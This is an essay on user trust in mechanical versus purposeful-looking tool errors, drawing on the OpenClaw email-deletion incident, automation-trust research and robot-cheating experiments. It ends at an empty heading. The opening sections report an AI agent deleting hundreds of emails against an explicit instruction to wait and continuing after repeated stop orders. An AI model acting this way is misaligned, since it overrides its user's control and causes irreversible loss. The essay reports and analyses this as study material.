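# Why users may prefer predictable, mechanical tool errors to errors that seem to come from an intelligent agent

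## Mechanical errors, purposeful errors and trust in a tool

People often seem to forgive a tool that fails through an evident fault, such as a stuck part, and to lose trust in one whose failures look like decisions, even when the second tool fails less often. This preference involves both predictability and apparent purpose. A stuck part tends to fail in the same way each time, and it doesn't give the impression that somebody or something meant it to fail. Researchers studied people's trust in autopilots and factory controllers long before AI agents existed. These agents carry out tasks for their users and describe what they are doing in ordinary sentences, which makes it much easier to see purpose in their failures.

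In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) at Meta's Superintelligence Labs, asked an agent called OpenClaw to go through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. OpenClaw is open-source software that runs on its owner's computer and, according to Krebs on Security (2026), takes actions there without waiting for a prompt. Yue told it "don't action until I tell you to", but it started deleting emails. A screenshot that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) described shows her writing four times in about three minutes, ending with "STOP OPENCLAW", while the agent kept issuing commands, including one labelled a "nuclear option". She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer, by which time hundreds of emails had been deleted.

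Afterwards she asked the agent whether it remembered her telling it to wait. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* quotes the agent's reply, which began, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." The agent then apologized and stated a new "hard rule" about getting approval first.

An ordinary mail filter could have deleted the same messages. Suppose its owner wrote a rule to trash newsletters older than a certain date but put "or" where the rule needed "and", so the filter trashed every newsletter and every other old message. The owner would lose the same emails and spend the same evening recovering what they could, but nobody would think to ask the filter whether it remembered its instructions. The owner would open the settings, find the wrong word and change it.

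### How an error looks and what caused it

The filter's failure is a mechanical error, which people explain by a cause such as a worn part or a misapplied fixed rule. OpenClaw's was a purposeful-looking error, which people explain by what the system wanted, knew or decided. Both definitions describe how people explain an error, not what happened inside the machine. In Yue's case, the most likely account of what happened inside is mundane.

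A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a session outgrows the window, the agent software replaces the older part of the conversation with a summary, which is called compaction. Yue had tried her workflow for weeks on a small "toy" inbox, but her real inbox was big enough to trigger compaction. She concluded that the summary had left out her instruction to wait, so the model continued with only the task of cleaning the inbox.

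In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in an experiment. They gave an agent a mailbox, tools for reading and deleting emails, and an instruction not to act until told, and ran the task 100 times. The agent deleted nothing before compaction. After compaction and a scripted message similar to "continue", it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions. This happened in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary dropped the instruction (37%) and 2 of the 25 where the summary kept it (8%). When the researchers repeated the instruction after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions, so the loss of the instruction explains much of the behaviour but not all of it.

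It also leaves gaps in Yue's own case. A forgotten instruction can explain why the deletions began, but hardly why they continued after she ordered the agent to stop. Readers and Yue herself have each guessed at a mechanism. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* reports a suggestion from readers that the software has a built-in response to a plain "stop", and none of the messages in her screenshot consists of that word alone. In a reply that appears in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue wrote that she had earlier removed every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files, and might have missed one.

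The confession is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Yue's question repeated her instruction and so put the rule back in the conversation before the model answered. "I remember" would have been a natural continuation whether or not the rule was still in the summary. *Understanding human failure*, a guide from a workplace safety toolkit, separates unintentional human errors, which include lapses of memory, from deliberate violations. The probable cause of Yue's loss resembles a lapse, although the agent's reply described a violation.

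Public accounts of the incident also mixed mechanical and purposeful language. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an entry in an AI incident database, describes the agent as malfunctioning "by ignoring a critical safety rule", which combines a mechanical verb with a purposeful one. In an opinion piece for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), James Lewis objects to describing machines as if they had purposes. He argues that machines have instructions and no intent, that nobody says a Tesla "went rogue" when it misses a stop sign, and that talk of rogue AI shifts liability from the people who wrote the program to the program itself.

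Lewis is right that the choice of words bears on blame, but a mechanical description can serve as an excuse just as well. *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) quotes Kate Crawford, a professor at the University of Southern California, on the Yue case. She complains of companies that shrug and answer that "the algorithm did it". People also use the language of purpose for things that have no purposes. In the surveys behind *People attribute purpose to autonomous vehicles when explaining their behavior* (2025), people explained what self-driving cars did in 14 traffic scenarios partly in terms of the cars' goals. Even if Lewis is correct about what machines are, whether an error looks purposeful still depends on who sees it, and that impression can affect whether they keep using the tool.

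An error can also seem mechanical when it is deliberate. If a shop till occasionally overcharges, most customers would call it faulty, though the owner may have programmed it to overcharge.

### Predictability as a separate dimension

An error is predictable if a user can foresee when it will happen and what form it will take, either from experience or from a stated rule. Both mechanical errors and errors that look purposeful can be predictable or unpredictable, which gives four combinations.

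| | Predictable | Unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| **Mechanical** | A stuck key on a keyboard | A loose contact in its cable |
| **Purposeful-looking** | A navigation app that always favours its sponsor's shops | A cheat who picks the moment |

An error can be predictable whether or not it serves someone's purpose. A typist with a stuck key knows which letter will be missing and can proofread for it. A loose contact in the keyboard has no purpose either, but it cuts out at moments the typist can't foresee. A navigation app that always sends drivers past its sponsor's shops does serve someone's purpose, yet a driver who has noticed can allow for the detour about as easily as the typist allows for the missing letter. A card cheat also acts on purpose, but is harder to predict because he waits until nobody is watching.

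People who say they prefer "dumb" errors usually have the stuck key in mind, and the cheat as its opposite. Those two differ in both predictability and purpose, so we can't tell from that preference which difference matters. We can isolate the effect of purpose by holding predictability fixed and comparing the stuck key with the navigation app, or the loose contact with the cheat. Comparing the stuck key with the loose contact shows the effect of predictability.

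Where an error falls in the table depends partly on what the user knows. Yue could not predict the deletions because she had learned little from her weeks with the toy inbox about the error boundary, the line between the inputs a system handles correctly and those it gets wrong. Someone who had measured compaction would have been less surprised. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) examined 269 constraints that users had set in 44 real sessions. Compaction lost 6.2% of the requirements about what to build, but 36.8% of the instructions about what to leave alone. Wang and colleagues found that, in one test setting, summaries kept about 90% of such constraints when the conversation was 10,000 tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that models process), and fewer as it grew towards 100,000. A user who knew these figures could have foreseen that a prohibition that held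 in a small inbox might be lost in a large one, but not in which session it would happen.

### Trust, reliance and expected loss

Either kind of failure damages trust. In *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review that much later work builds on, Lee and See treat trust as an attitude, a person's expectation that a system will serve their goals when they are uncertain and could be harmed. Both conditions are necessary, because a user who could check every step or had nothing to lose would not need trust.

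The review gives three grounds for this attitude. Performance is the system's record of reliability and ability. Process is how the system works and whether its methods suit the task. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether it is being used as they intended. The corresponding grounds for trust between people are ability, integrity and goodwill. The comparison is awkward for goodwill because, as Lee and See point out, automation has no intentions of its own. But it does carry its designers' intentions, and people may attribute motives to it as it takes on human features such as speech.

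Users can therefore lose trust in a tool's purpose in two different ways. The driver who stops trusting the navigation app because of its detour is correctly recognizing the company's aim, while the reader of OpenClaw's confession may be reacting to an aim that nobody had.

Yue's trust rested mainly on performance. The workflow had gone well for weeks, which she later said had made her overconfident. Lee and See note that trust based on a single ground can be volatile, whereas trust with several grounds can be quite stable. This suggests that the appearance of an error could matter by affecting which grounds a user doubts. The owner of the faulty mail filter learns that it is less reliable than it seemed and that one of its rules was wrong, but has no reason to doubt its purpose. The message "I violated it" invites doubt about purpose as well. Some evidence suggests that people do judge these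 grounds separately. In an experiment the review describes, which used a simulated pasteurisation plant, participants rated their trust on three separate scales. Changes in how well the plant ran mostly affected ratings of performance, while the presence or absence of a fault mostly affected ratings of process.

Reliance, unlike trust, means acting on a system's output. The two often move together, but an operator may trust an automatic controller and still not use it because switching it on takes longer than the emergency allows. Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues (2022), in *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels*, a proposal for rating the autonomy of spacecraft, note that people under a heavy workload are likely to rely on an automated assistant even if they do not trust it. Confidence in the alternative also matters. One study in Lee and See's review found that a navigation aid's mistakes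 reduced trust in it and use of it more among drivers in a familiar city than among drivers in an unfamiliar one. Experiments that ask people how they feel about a tool can therefore give different results from experiments that observe whether they use it, without either being wrong.

Neither trust nor reliance indicates how much a tool's failures will actually cost. For that the usual measure is expected loss: the harm of each possible failure multiplied by its probability, then summed. Suppose that a mail assistant misfiles a message in 1 session out of 100, which costs its user 2 minutes, and wipes the inbox in 1 session out of 10,000, which costs 3,000 minutes. Its expected loss per session is

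0.01 × 2 + 0.0001 × 3,000 = 0.02 + 0.30 = 0.32 minutes.

Nearly all of that expected loss comes from the wiped inbox, which is the assistant's worst-case error (the most harmful failure it could produce, however rarely). A cruder assistant that misfiles a message in 10 sessions out of 100 but can never delete anything has an expected loss of 0.1 × 2 = 0.20 minutes per session. It is the better choice even though it fails about ten times as often.

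Engineers who cannot quantify harm exactly use a coarser version of the same idea. The military risk matrix that Hobbs and colleagues reproduce grades failures by probability and severity. It rates both a frequent but negligible failure and an improbable catastrophe as "medium".

So a person who picks the tool with more errors may simply have calculated correctly, without considering how those errors look. But that calculation counts only minutes and emails, and leaves out the feeling of being let down. Economists who study dealings between people use the term "betrayal aversion" for an unwillingness to take a risk because the bad outcome would be a breach of trust as well as a material loss.

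### Two tools with the same record

Comparing the loose contact with the cheat nearly isolates the effect of purpose, but a cheat also does more harm by choosing moments when the stakes are high. A cleaner comparison would use two tools with the same error rate and the same harm, whose failures differ only in whether they look deliberate.

Two hypothetical mail assistants each wrongly delete a batch of 20 messages once in 500 sessions, at times users can't predict, and the user needs 30 minutes to restore them. After a failure, one assistant displays "Rule 14 matched 20 messages in error." The other displays "I knew you wanted to approve this first, but I decided these were not worth keeping." Both have the same expected loss of 30 ÷ 500 = 0.06 minutes per session.

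Many people would probably still want the assistant with Rule 14, for either of two reasons. Some would not fully accept that the two records are identical and will stay that way. They would take "I decided" as a sign that the next failure might be larger or come when they were not looking, which may be a sensible inference for a user who has seen one failure and knows nothing of the other 499 sessions. Others would accept that the records are and will remain identical, but would still mind the chosen deletion more.

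An experimenter could measure the preference by gradually raising the Rule 14 assistant's failure rate until the user switches. Someone who stays with it at one failure in 400 sessions but leaves at one in 300 will accept at least 0.015 but less than 0.04 extra minutes of expected loss per session to avoid a failure that looks like a decision.

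## What makes an error predictable, and what that does for trust

A user who wants to foresee a tool's failures has to learn its error boundary, which separates the inputs it handles correctly from those it gets wrong. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, warn against confusing this with the decision boundary, a more familiar term in machine learning for the line between inputs that get different answers. A spam filter's decision boundary separates the messages it blocks from those it lets through, but its error boundary is different because both groups usually include some messages sorted correctly and some sorted wrongly.

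Users form an idea of where the error boundary lies, which Bansal and colleagues call a mental model. If that idea is wrong, they will accept some wrong outputs and reject some correct ones.

How easily users learn when a system will fail depends partly on how simply those cases can be described. Suppose a system that predicts which hospital patients will need readmission goes wrong for young patients with low blood pressure. A doctor can remember that rule, but it becomes harder to remember if the system also goes wrong for old patients with high blood pressure, and harder still with each additional group.

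It also matters whether the system always errs inside the boundary and never outside it. If it misjudges every young patient with low blood pressure and nobody else, the doctor knows when to ignore it. If it gets one in ten of those patients right, ignoring it for that whole group is a slightly less reliable rule. Bansal and colleagues call such a boundary more stochastic, or more subject to chance.

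Some of this apparent randomness comes from what the user can't see. A loose contact in a keyboard cable may cut out whenever the cable bends past a certain angle. The fault is regular, but it seems random to a typist watching the screen. Bansal and colleagues give the example of a doctor and an AI system that have different information about the same patient. The doctor may know that the patient skips the prescribed pills, while the system has the latest test results. If the system's failures depend on something in those results, the doctor will see it succeed with one patient and fail with another who seems the same.

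### Learning when to ignore an assistant

Bansal and colleagues tested both properties in a game played by 25 workers per condition, hired on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Objects of various shapes, sizes and colours moved along an assembly line, and the workers had to decide whether each one was defective. An AI assistant called Marvin made a recommendation. Accepting it earned 4 cents if Marvin was right and cost 16 cents if Marvin was wrong. Workers could instead press a "compute" button, which gave the correct answer but earned nothing. A random procedure had determined which objects counted as defective, so the workers couldn't learn to judge the objects themselves and could make money only by working out when Marvin failed.

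If *p* is the chance that Marvin is right about an object, accepting its advice pays on average only when

4*p* − 16(1 − *p*) > 0, that is, when *p* > 0.8.

A worker who knew only that Marvin was right three times out of four would do best by never accepting its advice, and would earn nothing. To make money from Marvin's advice, the worker would have to know which objects it got wrong.

On average, workers learned this, and their earnings moved closer to the best possible score over the rounds. The learning could be uneven, as one worker's record shows. Marvin was failing on all small circles, but after an expensive mistake she began to override it only on small red ones. She then lost money on small blue circles and had to learn those separately. After one more mistake on a red one, she began to treat all small circles alike. Most of her wrong decisions came before round 45.

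Workers scored higher when Marvin's failures fitted a single description, such as "red and square", than when they fitted either of two, such as "red and square, or small and circular". Scores generally fell as the number of visible features rose, since there were more possible rules to consider. But including another feature in a single description raised scores, even though this made the rule longer, because it made Marvin's failures more specific.

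The effect of randomness depended on where it occurred. In some conditions, Marvin failed on 85% or 70% of the objects inside the described region and never outside it. The share of workers choosing the best action rose during these games, although the added randomness made it harder for them to trust Marvin and learn the rule. In another condition, Marvin failed on 85% of the objects inside the region and 15% of those outside it, and the share choosing the best action stayed close to 50% throughout.

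The payoffs may help explain why this last condition was so hard. Outside the region Marvin was right 85% of the time, so accepting its advice earned an average of 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1 cent, compared with 4 cents when the boundary was clean. Even a worker who knew the rule therefore gained much less from it. The rule was also harder to discover, because every failure outside the region looked like evidence for some other rule.

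These results probably make learning look easier than it usually is. The researchers discarded the lowest-scoring quarter of workers to remove people who weren't trying, which may also have removed some who tried but never found the rule. Workers were also told after every decision whether it was right, and users of real tools often don't get that feedback. The game measured only reliance on Marvin, so the results don't show how workers felt about it.

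Still, Bansal and colleagues conclude that two equally accurate systems can produce different results when people work with them, and that it can be worth giving up a little accuracy for a cleaner boundary. An update that makes a system more accurate can do harm if it moves a boundary that users have already learned.

Users can understand how a system works and still not know when it will fail. In *From Use to Oversight*, 48 people wrote a cover letter with an assistant that occasionally suggested ungrammatical text. Those who had read a description of how it worked understood it better and found it more usable, but their letters contained more grammatical errors. An explanation that makes a tool feel familiar may lead people to check it less, unless it also covers where errors are likely.

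### Knowing how often is different from knowing when

Somebody who calls heads on every toss of a fair coin knows that about half the calls will be wrong but can't predict which ones. Conversely, a driver may know that a navigation device loses its signal in every tunnel but not how many tunnels are on the next trip. The driver can foresee each failure on the approach to a tunnel but can't say how often the device will fail.

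A known error rate is enough for comparing the expected loss of two tools or planning for the total number of errors. Suppose an office scans 10,000 invoices with software that misreads 1% of them, with each error independent of the others. The office should expect about 100 errors, and there is roughly a 95% chance that the number will be between 80 and 120. The manager can hire someone to deal with the complaints, and could fairly call the software predictable. A customer could fairly disagree, because the rate doesn't show whether a particular invoice was misread. Nor can a clerk tell from the rate which invoices to check, whereas a clerk who knew the error boundary could check only those near it.

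Advertised accuracy figures are rates of this kind. They can reassure a user about average performance without making the next failure any less surprising. Failures may be especially hard to predict from such figures when the tool is a language model. *Rethink Your Mental Model in the Age of Generative AI* (Saßmannshausen and Wagener, 2026) argues that mental models carried over from deterministic technologies don't accurately describe these systems, which can outperform people at one task and fail at another for no clear reason.

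### Errors that nobody notices

In 2013, some Xerox copiers were found to be replacing digits in documents with other digits that looked clean. Most people expect a failing copier to produce smudges, streaks or blank pages, which readers can see and take as a reason to check the original. A crisp 8 in place of a 6 gives them no visible sign of an error.

Noticing an error is different from being able to predict it. When a copier jams at random, the blank pages are unpredictable but obvious. If a copier turned every 6 into an 8, the error would be completely regular, but somebody who saw only the copies might use it for years without suspecting anything. Users have to notice errors to learn the boundary from experience. Workers could learn Marvin's boundary because the game showed them the outcome of every decision. The owner of the digit-swapping copier gets no such feedback and would have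 to rely on a warning from someone who had compared copies with originals.

Machine translation has the same problem. A bad translation may be clumsy but roughly faithful, or it may read well and mean something else. Readers who don't know the source language can see the clumsiness but can't tell that the meaning is wrong. *Fluency Over Adequacy* (Martindale and Carpuat, 2018) mentions a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested in 2017 because of an inaccurate Facebook translation. In the systems the paper examined, only 434 of 43,911 translated segments, or about 1%, were fluent but misleading.

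The experiment tested how each kind of error affects trust. Participants saw five translations in sequence, supposedly from one system. The first three and the last were good. For the fourth, 29 participants saw a good translation, 32 a clumsy one, and 28 a fluent but misleading one. After each translation, participants rated it and the system, then saw a human translation of the same passage and could revise their ratings.

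The clumsy translation damaged trust more than the misleading one, the opposite of what Martindale and Carpuat had expected. In an earlier face-recognition experiment by other researchers, people had lost more trust after accepting a wrong suggestion than after rejecting one, and readers are likely to accept a misleading translation. The clumsy translation reduced average trust in the system from 3.50 to 2.31, though trust recovered as soon as the next good translation appeared. After the misleading translation, the change in trust did not differ significantly from the change in the group that had seen only good translations. Even when participants could see the correct version, their average trust in the misleading translation went from 3.00 to 3.11, a difference well within chance.

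The study was a small pilot with one example of each kind of error. Participants had nothing to lose by being misled, and the researchers did not check whether they had understood the human translation, so some may not have realised that the two versions disagreed. There was also a good reason, beyond taste, to trust the clumsy translation less. Half of the people who had understood all the good translations answered a simple question about the clumsy one incorrectly.

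Even so, the results point to a complication in people's preference for "dumb" errors. The errors they have in mind, such as the stuck key that leaves a gap in every word, are usually easy to see as well as mechanical and predictable. That visibility may account for some of the goodwill towards them. A mechanical error that stays hidden, as in the Xerox copiers, deserves no such goodwill. Users may keep trusting the machine for a long time because they don't know about the error.

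### Constant and variable faults

*Navigating AI Errors* (2026) points out that few experiments have directly compared different patterns of error. The classic one is in Muir and Moray's *Trust in automation. Part II* (1996), where participants ran a simulated milk pasteurisation plant and could control a pump by hand or leave it to an automatic controller. The pump had a constant fault in some sessions and a fault that varied from moment to moment in others.

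According to Lee and See, in this experiment and later work by Moray and others, a small fault with unpredictable results reduced trust more than a large constant one. Trust could even grow despite a systematic fault if the operators found a way to control for it. Lee and See also describe research in which people kept relying on faulty automation when they had known about the fault beforehand.

An operator who notices a constant fault can correct for it, which isn't possible with a random one. For the doctoral thesis *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (2020), Jieun Lee rebuilt the plant and repeated the experiment. The constant fault made the pump deliver 10% more than the operator requested. The variable fault added a random error with a standard deviation of 2%, so about 95% of responses fell within 4% of the target. An operator who knows about the constant fault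 and wants a flow of 100 can ask for 91 and get almost exactly the right amount. Without correction, though, the constant fault leaves the flow much further from the target than the variable one does.

The repetition did not reproduce the original result for the pump, whose type of fault had no significant effect on overall trust. On a scale of 0 to 100, trust averaged about 80 when the pump worked properly, 76 with the constant fault and 80 with the variable one. Participants performed worse with the constant fault, successfully pasteurising 90.8% of the milk compared with 95.1% with the variable fault. Jieun Lee suggests that participants may have based their trust on their scores, which they cared about a great deal.

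Faults in the pump's display gave a result closer to the original. Average trust was 83 when the display was accurate, 79 when it was always wrong by the same proportion, and 75 when its error varied. Only the difference between the accurate display and the variable-error display was reported as significant.

This study was too small to overturn the earlier finding. Twelve male students took part, and the analysis covers only nine of them because the other three let the plant crash. But it suggests that the finding depends on how much people use the automatic controller. The original participants used it only about 12% of the time, while those in the repetition used it about 64% of the time. Knowing that the pump always runs 10% high is useful to somebody who sets it by hand, but may be of very little use to somebody who leaves the job to the controller.

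A predictable fault can still reduce trust. Muir and Moray found that any sign of incompetence in the automation reduced trust significantly, even when it had no effect on how well the plant ran. Distrust of one function of a component also spread to another function of the same component, but not to independent components. *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect* (2026) reports four experiments in which people generalised more broadly from an AI's error than from a comparable human one, apparently because they thought AI was inflexible and unable to learn from its mistakes. A user who reasons this way may avoid a system for many tasks it does well, however regular its errors are.

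### When accuracy mattered more

Gajos, Everitt and colleagues (2008) found in *Predictability and Accuracy in Adaptive User Interfaces* that accuracy mattered more than predictability for most of what they measured. They had expected something like the opposite, that people would care enough about predictability to prefer a simple tool with a clear rule to a more accurate one that they can't figure out.

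Twenty-three experienced computer users tried a version of Microsoft Word with an extra toolbar whose eight buttons changed as they worked. Participants saw a picture of a button and had to find and click it, either on the changing toolbar or in its usual place in the menus. In the predictable conditions, the toolbar held the eight buttons the person had used most recently, while in the unpredictable conditions it changed at random. The researchers set the toolbar to contain the needed button either 50% or 70% of the time, and every participant tried all four combinations of predictability and accuracy.

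Higher accuracy made people faster and increased how often they used the toolbar when it could help them, from 70.6% to 86.4% of the time. Predictability had no significant effect on speed or use. The most informative comparison is between the predictable but less accurate toolbar and the random but more accurate one.

| | Predictable, 50% accurate | Random, 70% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Time to finish the task | 199 seconds | 176 seconds |
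| Rated useful (out of 7) | 3.73 | 4.77 |
| Rated frustrating | 3.50 | 2.55 |
| Rated predictable | 3.82 | 3.00 |
| Felt in control | 4.41 | 4.27 |

People could tell that the random toolbar was less predictable, but they still found it more useful and less frustrating.

Predictability did help a little. In a follow-up session, the researchers tracked the eye movements of 16 participants. People looked at the toolbar first and failed to find the button 41% of the time when it was random, about what chance would produce, and 34% of the time when it was predictable. With the predictable toolbar, they had some idea of when to look, but the benefit was too small to show up in their overall speed.

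The task probably explains much of this. When the toolbar made an error, a button was simply missing from it, and the user could see that at a glance and find the button in its usual place. Remembering the last eight buttons may well have taken more effort than looking. With Marvin, workers could not see an error until they had accepted the advice and lost 16 cents. An accurate but inscrutable tool is a good choice when its errors are visible and easy to work around. Predictability becomes more valuable when people have to decide whether to rely on an output before they can tell if it is wrong, and when the loss from a mistake is much larger than the gain from a success. Neither experiment varied these conditions systematically, so this is an inference from comparing two quite different tasks.

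### Comfort without better results

Predictability affected how people felt even where it did not affect their performance. Participants in the toolbar experiment rated their sense of control at 4.73 out of 7 when the toolbar was predictable and 3.73 when it was random. Gajos and colleagues conclude that accuracy and predictability contribute to different aspects of satisfaction, so a gain in one can't fully make up for a loss in the other.

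Part of the discomfort may come from uncertainty itself, apart from any harm that follows. De Berker and colleagues (2016) measured people's stress while varying the chance that they would receive an electric shock, which can separate two explanations. If stress comes from dread of the shock, it should rise with the probability and peak when the shock is certain. If it comes from not knowing, it should peak at a probability of one half. For an event with probability *p*, a common measure of uncertainty is the variance, *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 at even odds, 0.09 when the chance is 10% or 90%, and zero when the outcome is certain.

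Even a clear finding that uncertainty about shocks is stressful would only partly support the idea that a tool that always fails on a certain input is less stressful than one that fails half the time. Somebody waiting for a shock can usually only wait, whereas the user of a tool can check the output, keep a backup or do the job by hand. A shock is also brief and impossible to miss, while a wrong digit in a contract may be found years later or never. The user may therefore not know whether an error has already happened, which is a different experience from waiting for a shock.

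Uncertainty of the kind that peaks at even odds can't be the main reason why a rare tool failure troubles people. Few people keep using a tool that fails half the time. At a failure rate of 1% the variance is about 0.01, and at 0.1% it is about 0.001. If discomfort followed variance, people would hardly worry about tools that rarely fail, but many clearly do.

The toolbar experiment also shows how hard it is to change only predictability. The random toolbar had no strategy, and many participants described its behaviour as random. Yet they often assumed that it had a purpose they couldn't work out, and that it was trying to "guess" or "help". Some of their dissatisfaction may therefore have come from seeing the toolbar as a helper that was bad at its job.

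## When people see an agent behind a failure

The philosopher Daniel Dennett described three "stances", or ways of predicting what a thing will do. They help explain how people come to see an agent behind a failure, as many users of the random toolbar did.

An observer can predict what a robot vacuum cleaner will do in three ways. The physical stance uses the cleaner's physical state and the laws of nature, for example to work out how long the battery can drive the wheels across a thick carpet. Few owners know enough to do this. The design stance is much easier because the observer just assumes that the cleaner will do what its makers built it to do, such as turning round when its bumper touches a wall. An observer who takes the intentional stance treats the cleaner as if it had beliefs and aims, and predicts that it will head for the hall because it "wants" to recharge and "knows" that the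 dock is there. The observer doesn't have to believe that the machine literally wants anything, but, as *The roles of cognitive dissonance and normative reasoning* explains, does assume that it is rational, predictable and consistent.

People use most tools from the design stance, which stops working when a tool no longer does what its makers intended. An observer can then look for a mechanical explanation, either a broken part or a mistake in the design, such as the "or" in place of "and" that the owner of the mail filter found. But somebody who can't see inside the machine, or wouldn't understand what was there, may find it easier to ask what the machine was trying to do. According to *Seeing Minds in Others*, people seem to fall back on intentional explanations of machines when they are very uncertain and have no better explanation, for instance because they know little about computers.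 Similar biases appear when people feel they lack control or suspect that the behaviour they are watching is random.

### Unpredictable machines seem to have minds

*Causes and consequences of mind perception* (2010) points out that a car seems mindless while it responds predictably to its driver, but might seem to have a mind of its own once it starts lurching forward during braking. Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues tested this idea in 2010 with descriptions of gadgets, some of which worked predictably and some unpredictably. *The Consequences of Anthropomorphic and Teleological Beliefs in a Global Pandemic* reports that participants attributed human qualities to the unpredictable gadgets significantly more. They only read about the gadgets, so the result doesn't show how they would have reacted to one that had just ruined their work.

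The usual explanation is that people want to deal effectively with the things around them, and treating a puzzling machine as if it had goals gives them a way to predict it. *Two motivations for two dimensions of mind* (2011) cites several studies, including one by Morewedge (2009), for the broader claim that people see more mind in others when they want control and predictability. *The Impact of Human–Robot Synchronization on Anthropomorphization* describes a second possible explanation. Unpredictable behaviour may make a machine seem autonomous, and because people are autonomous too, observers then credit it with other human characteristics.

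If either explanation is right, unpredictability can itself make errors seem deliberate. A loose contact that keeps cutting out at awkward moments may start to resemble the card cheat. A researcher who makes a tool's errors less regular will probably also make the tool seem more like an agent, and either change could reduce trust. In the early pasteurisation experiments, the extra distrust of variable faults may have come partly from this appearance of agency, although nobody asked the operators whether the pump seemed to have a mind.

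The influence may also run the other way, since people who attribute human qualities to a machine tend to see it as more predictable. That impression can be wrong. For example, an owner who thinks the vacuum cleaner "hates" the bedroom rug will expect trouble wherever the rug goes. But if the real cause is a sensor that reads dark surfaces as a drop, moving the rug won't prevent the same failure on the dark kitchen tiles.

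### The robot that changed its hand

In 2010 Short and colleagues published an experiment that compared two failures with nearly the same result. According to *CS 309 Autonomous Intelligent Robotics*, teaching slides by Justin Hart, one of the researchers, participants played 20 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against a humanoid robot called Nico, which a researcher secretly controlled. The robot played fairly throughout with one group. With a second group, it declared itself the winner in three rounds that it had lost or tied. With a third group, it made the same false claim in three rounds but also changed its hand to the winning symbol.

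Participants thought the false announcement was a malfunction and the changed hand was cheating. They also engaged more with the robot that changed its hand and saw more agency in it, meaning a capacity to act on its own aims.

In both cases, every error gave the robot a round it had not won, so neither the harm to the player nor the benefit to the robot can explain why people saw the two failures so differently. A likelier explanation is that people can easily imagine a mechanical cause for only one of them. A robot might announce the wrong result because its camera misread a hand or its software played the wrong recording. But to change its hand to the winning symbol, it would have to see what the player had thrown, work out what beats it and move its fingers accordingly, and it is hard to think of a fault that would make it do all this three times.

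The false announcement still did some damage, as Ullman, Leite and colleagues (2014) note in *Smart Human, Smarter Robot* that both groups who met a cheating robot rated the game as less fair and honest than the group who played a fair one. People also do not always excuse a spoken error as a malfunction. Live Science's *Humans Willing to Blame Robots for Causing Harm* describes an experiment in which a robot called Robovie gave students the wrong count of the items they had found in a scavenger hunt, which cost them a $20 prize. Most argued with it, and some accused it of lying or cheating. About 65% of the 40 students held it at least somewhat morally accountable, though less so than a person. They may have blamed the robot because they lost money or because they had talked with it.

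### Cheating, cursing and losing

Ullman and colleagues tested whether cheating affects people's opinions of a robot as it does their opinions of a person. They showed people two videos of Battleship, a game in which players hide ships on a grid and call out shots at each other's. A player named Kevin followed the rules in one video, but in the other he moved a ship out of the line of fire and called the shot a miss. Kevin was a man for 87 of the 179 people in the final sample and a robot for the other 92.

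| Average rating (out of 7) | Honest human | Cheating human | Honest robot | Cheating robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness | 5.38 | 1.88 | 5.63 | 2.36 |
| Intelligence | 4.68 | 4.48 | 4.95 | 5.22 |
| Intentionality | 5.02 | 5.81 | 4.91 | 5.29 |

Cheating lowered the robot's trustworthiness score almost as much as the man's, but that score combined ratings of fairness, honesty and trustworthiness, which cheating was almost certain to lower. The intentionality ratings are more relevant here. They rose with cheating by only 0.38 points for the robot, compared with 0.79 for the man, and even the honest robot scored close to 5. Ullman and colleagues suspect that the question may have confused people. The cheating robot also seemed slightly more intelligent to participants than the honest one, while the cheating man seemed slightly less intelligent than the honest man, perhaps because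 people did not expect a robot to think of cheating.

Litoiu and colleagues returned to rock-paper-scissors in 2015 and varied who gained from the cheat. Their robot changed its hand to win, to lose, or to tie from either a winning or a losing position. *Perceived Agency of a Social Norm Violating Robot* (Yasuda, Doheny and colleagues, 2020) reports that people were more likely to see the robot as an agent when it cheated to win than in any other condition. Litoiu and colleagues took this as evidence that people have a "cheating detector", which evolved to protect them from exploitation.

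This result shows that the movement alone was not enough, since a robot that cheats to lose has to read the player's hand just as accurately. A cheating detector is one possible explanation. Another is that people may look for an outside agent more readily behind a bad outcome than behind a good one, and only the robot that cheated to win made the player lose. One other condition is slight evidence against this second explanation, because a robot that cheats to turn its own loss into a tie takes a win away from the player, which is also a bad outcome, although a milder one.

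Yasuda and colleagues tested a third possibility, that any breach of a social norm suggests a mind. The norm is enough to explain why somebody puts a wrapper in a bin, but if they drop it in the street, observers look for a reason in the person, such as laziness. Eighty people, in four groups of 20, each played 30 rounds against a small humanoid robot. The robot behaved oddly the first two times it lost between rounds 11 and 20. Depending on the group, it changed its hand to win, swore, told the player "you still suck at this game", or said that it needed to stretch its hand.

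All three norm violations produced more emotion than the stretching did. The swearing and insults mostly amused people, while the cheating produced more anger, surprise and confusion. Players who met the cheating robot spoke 35% of all their words during the two rounds when it cheated, compared with 15% for the insulting robot, 10% for the swearing robot and 7% for the stretching robot. In answers written after the game, people described the cheating robot as an agent, and as having beliefs, intentions or desires, significantly more often than they did the stretching robot.

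The experiment does not establish that only cheating gives people a lasting impression of an agent. In the written answers, the swearing and insulting robots did not differ significantly from either the stretching robot or the cheating robot. With 20 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. Yasuda and colleagues also point out that the robot swore or insulted people in exactly the same words both times, which may have seemed "more robotic", whereas its cheating varied with the player's hand. Predictability may have affected how purposeful the machine looked here too. Cheating was also the only one of the three violations that made the player lose the round.

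### Inability and lack of effort

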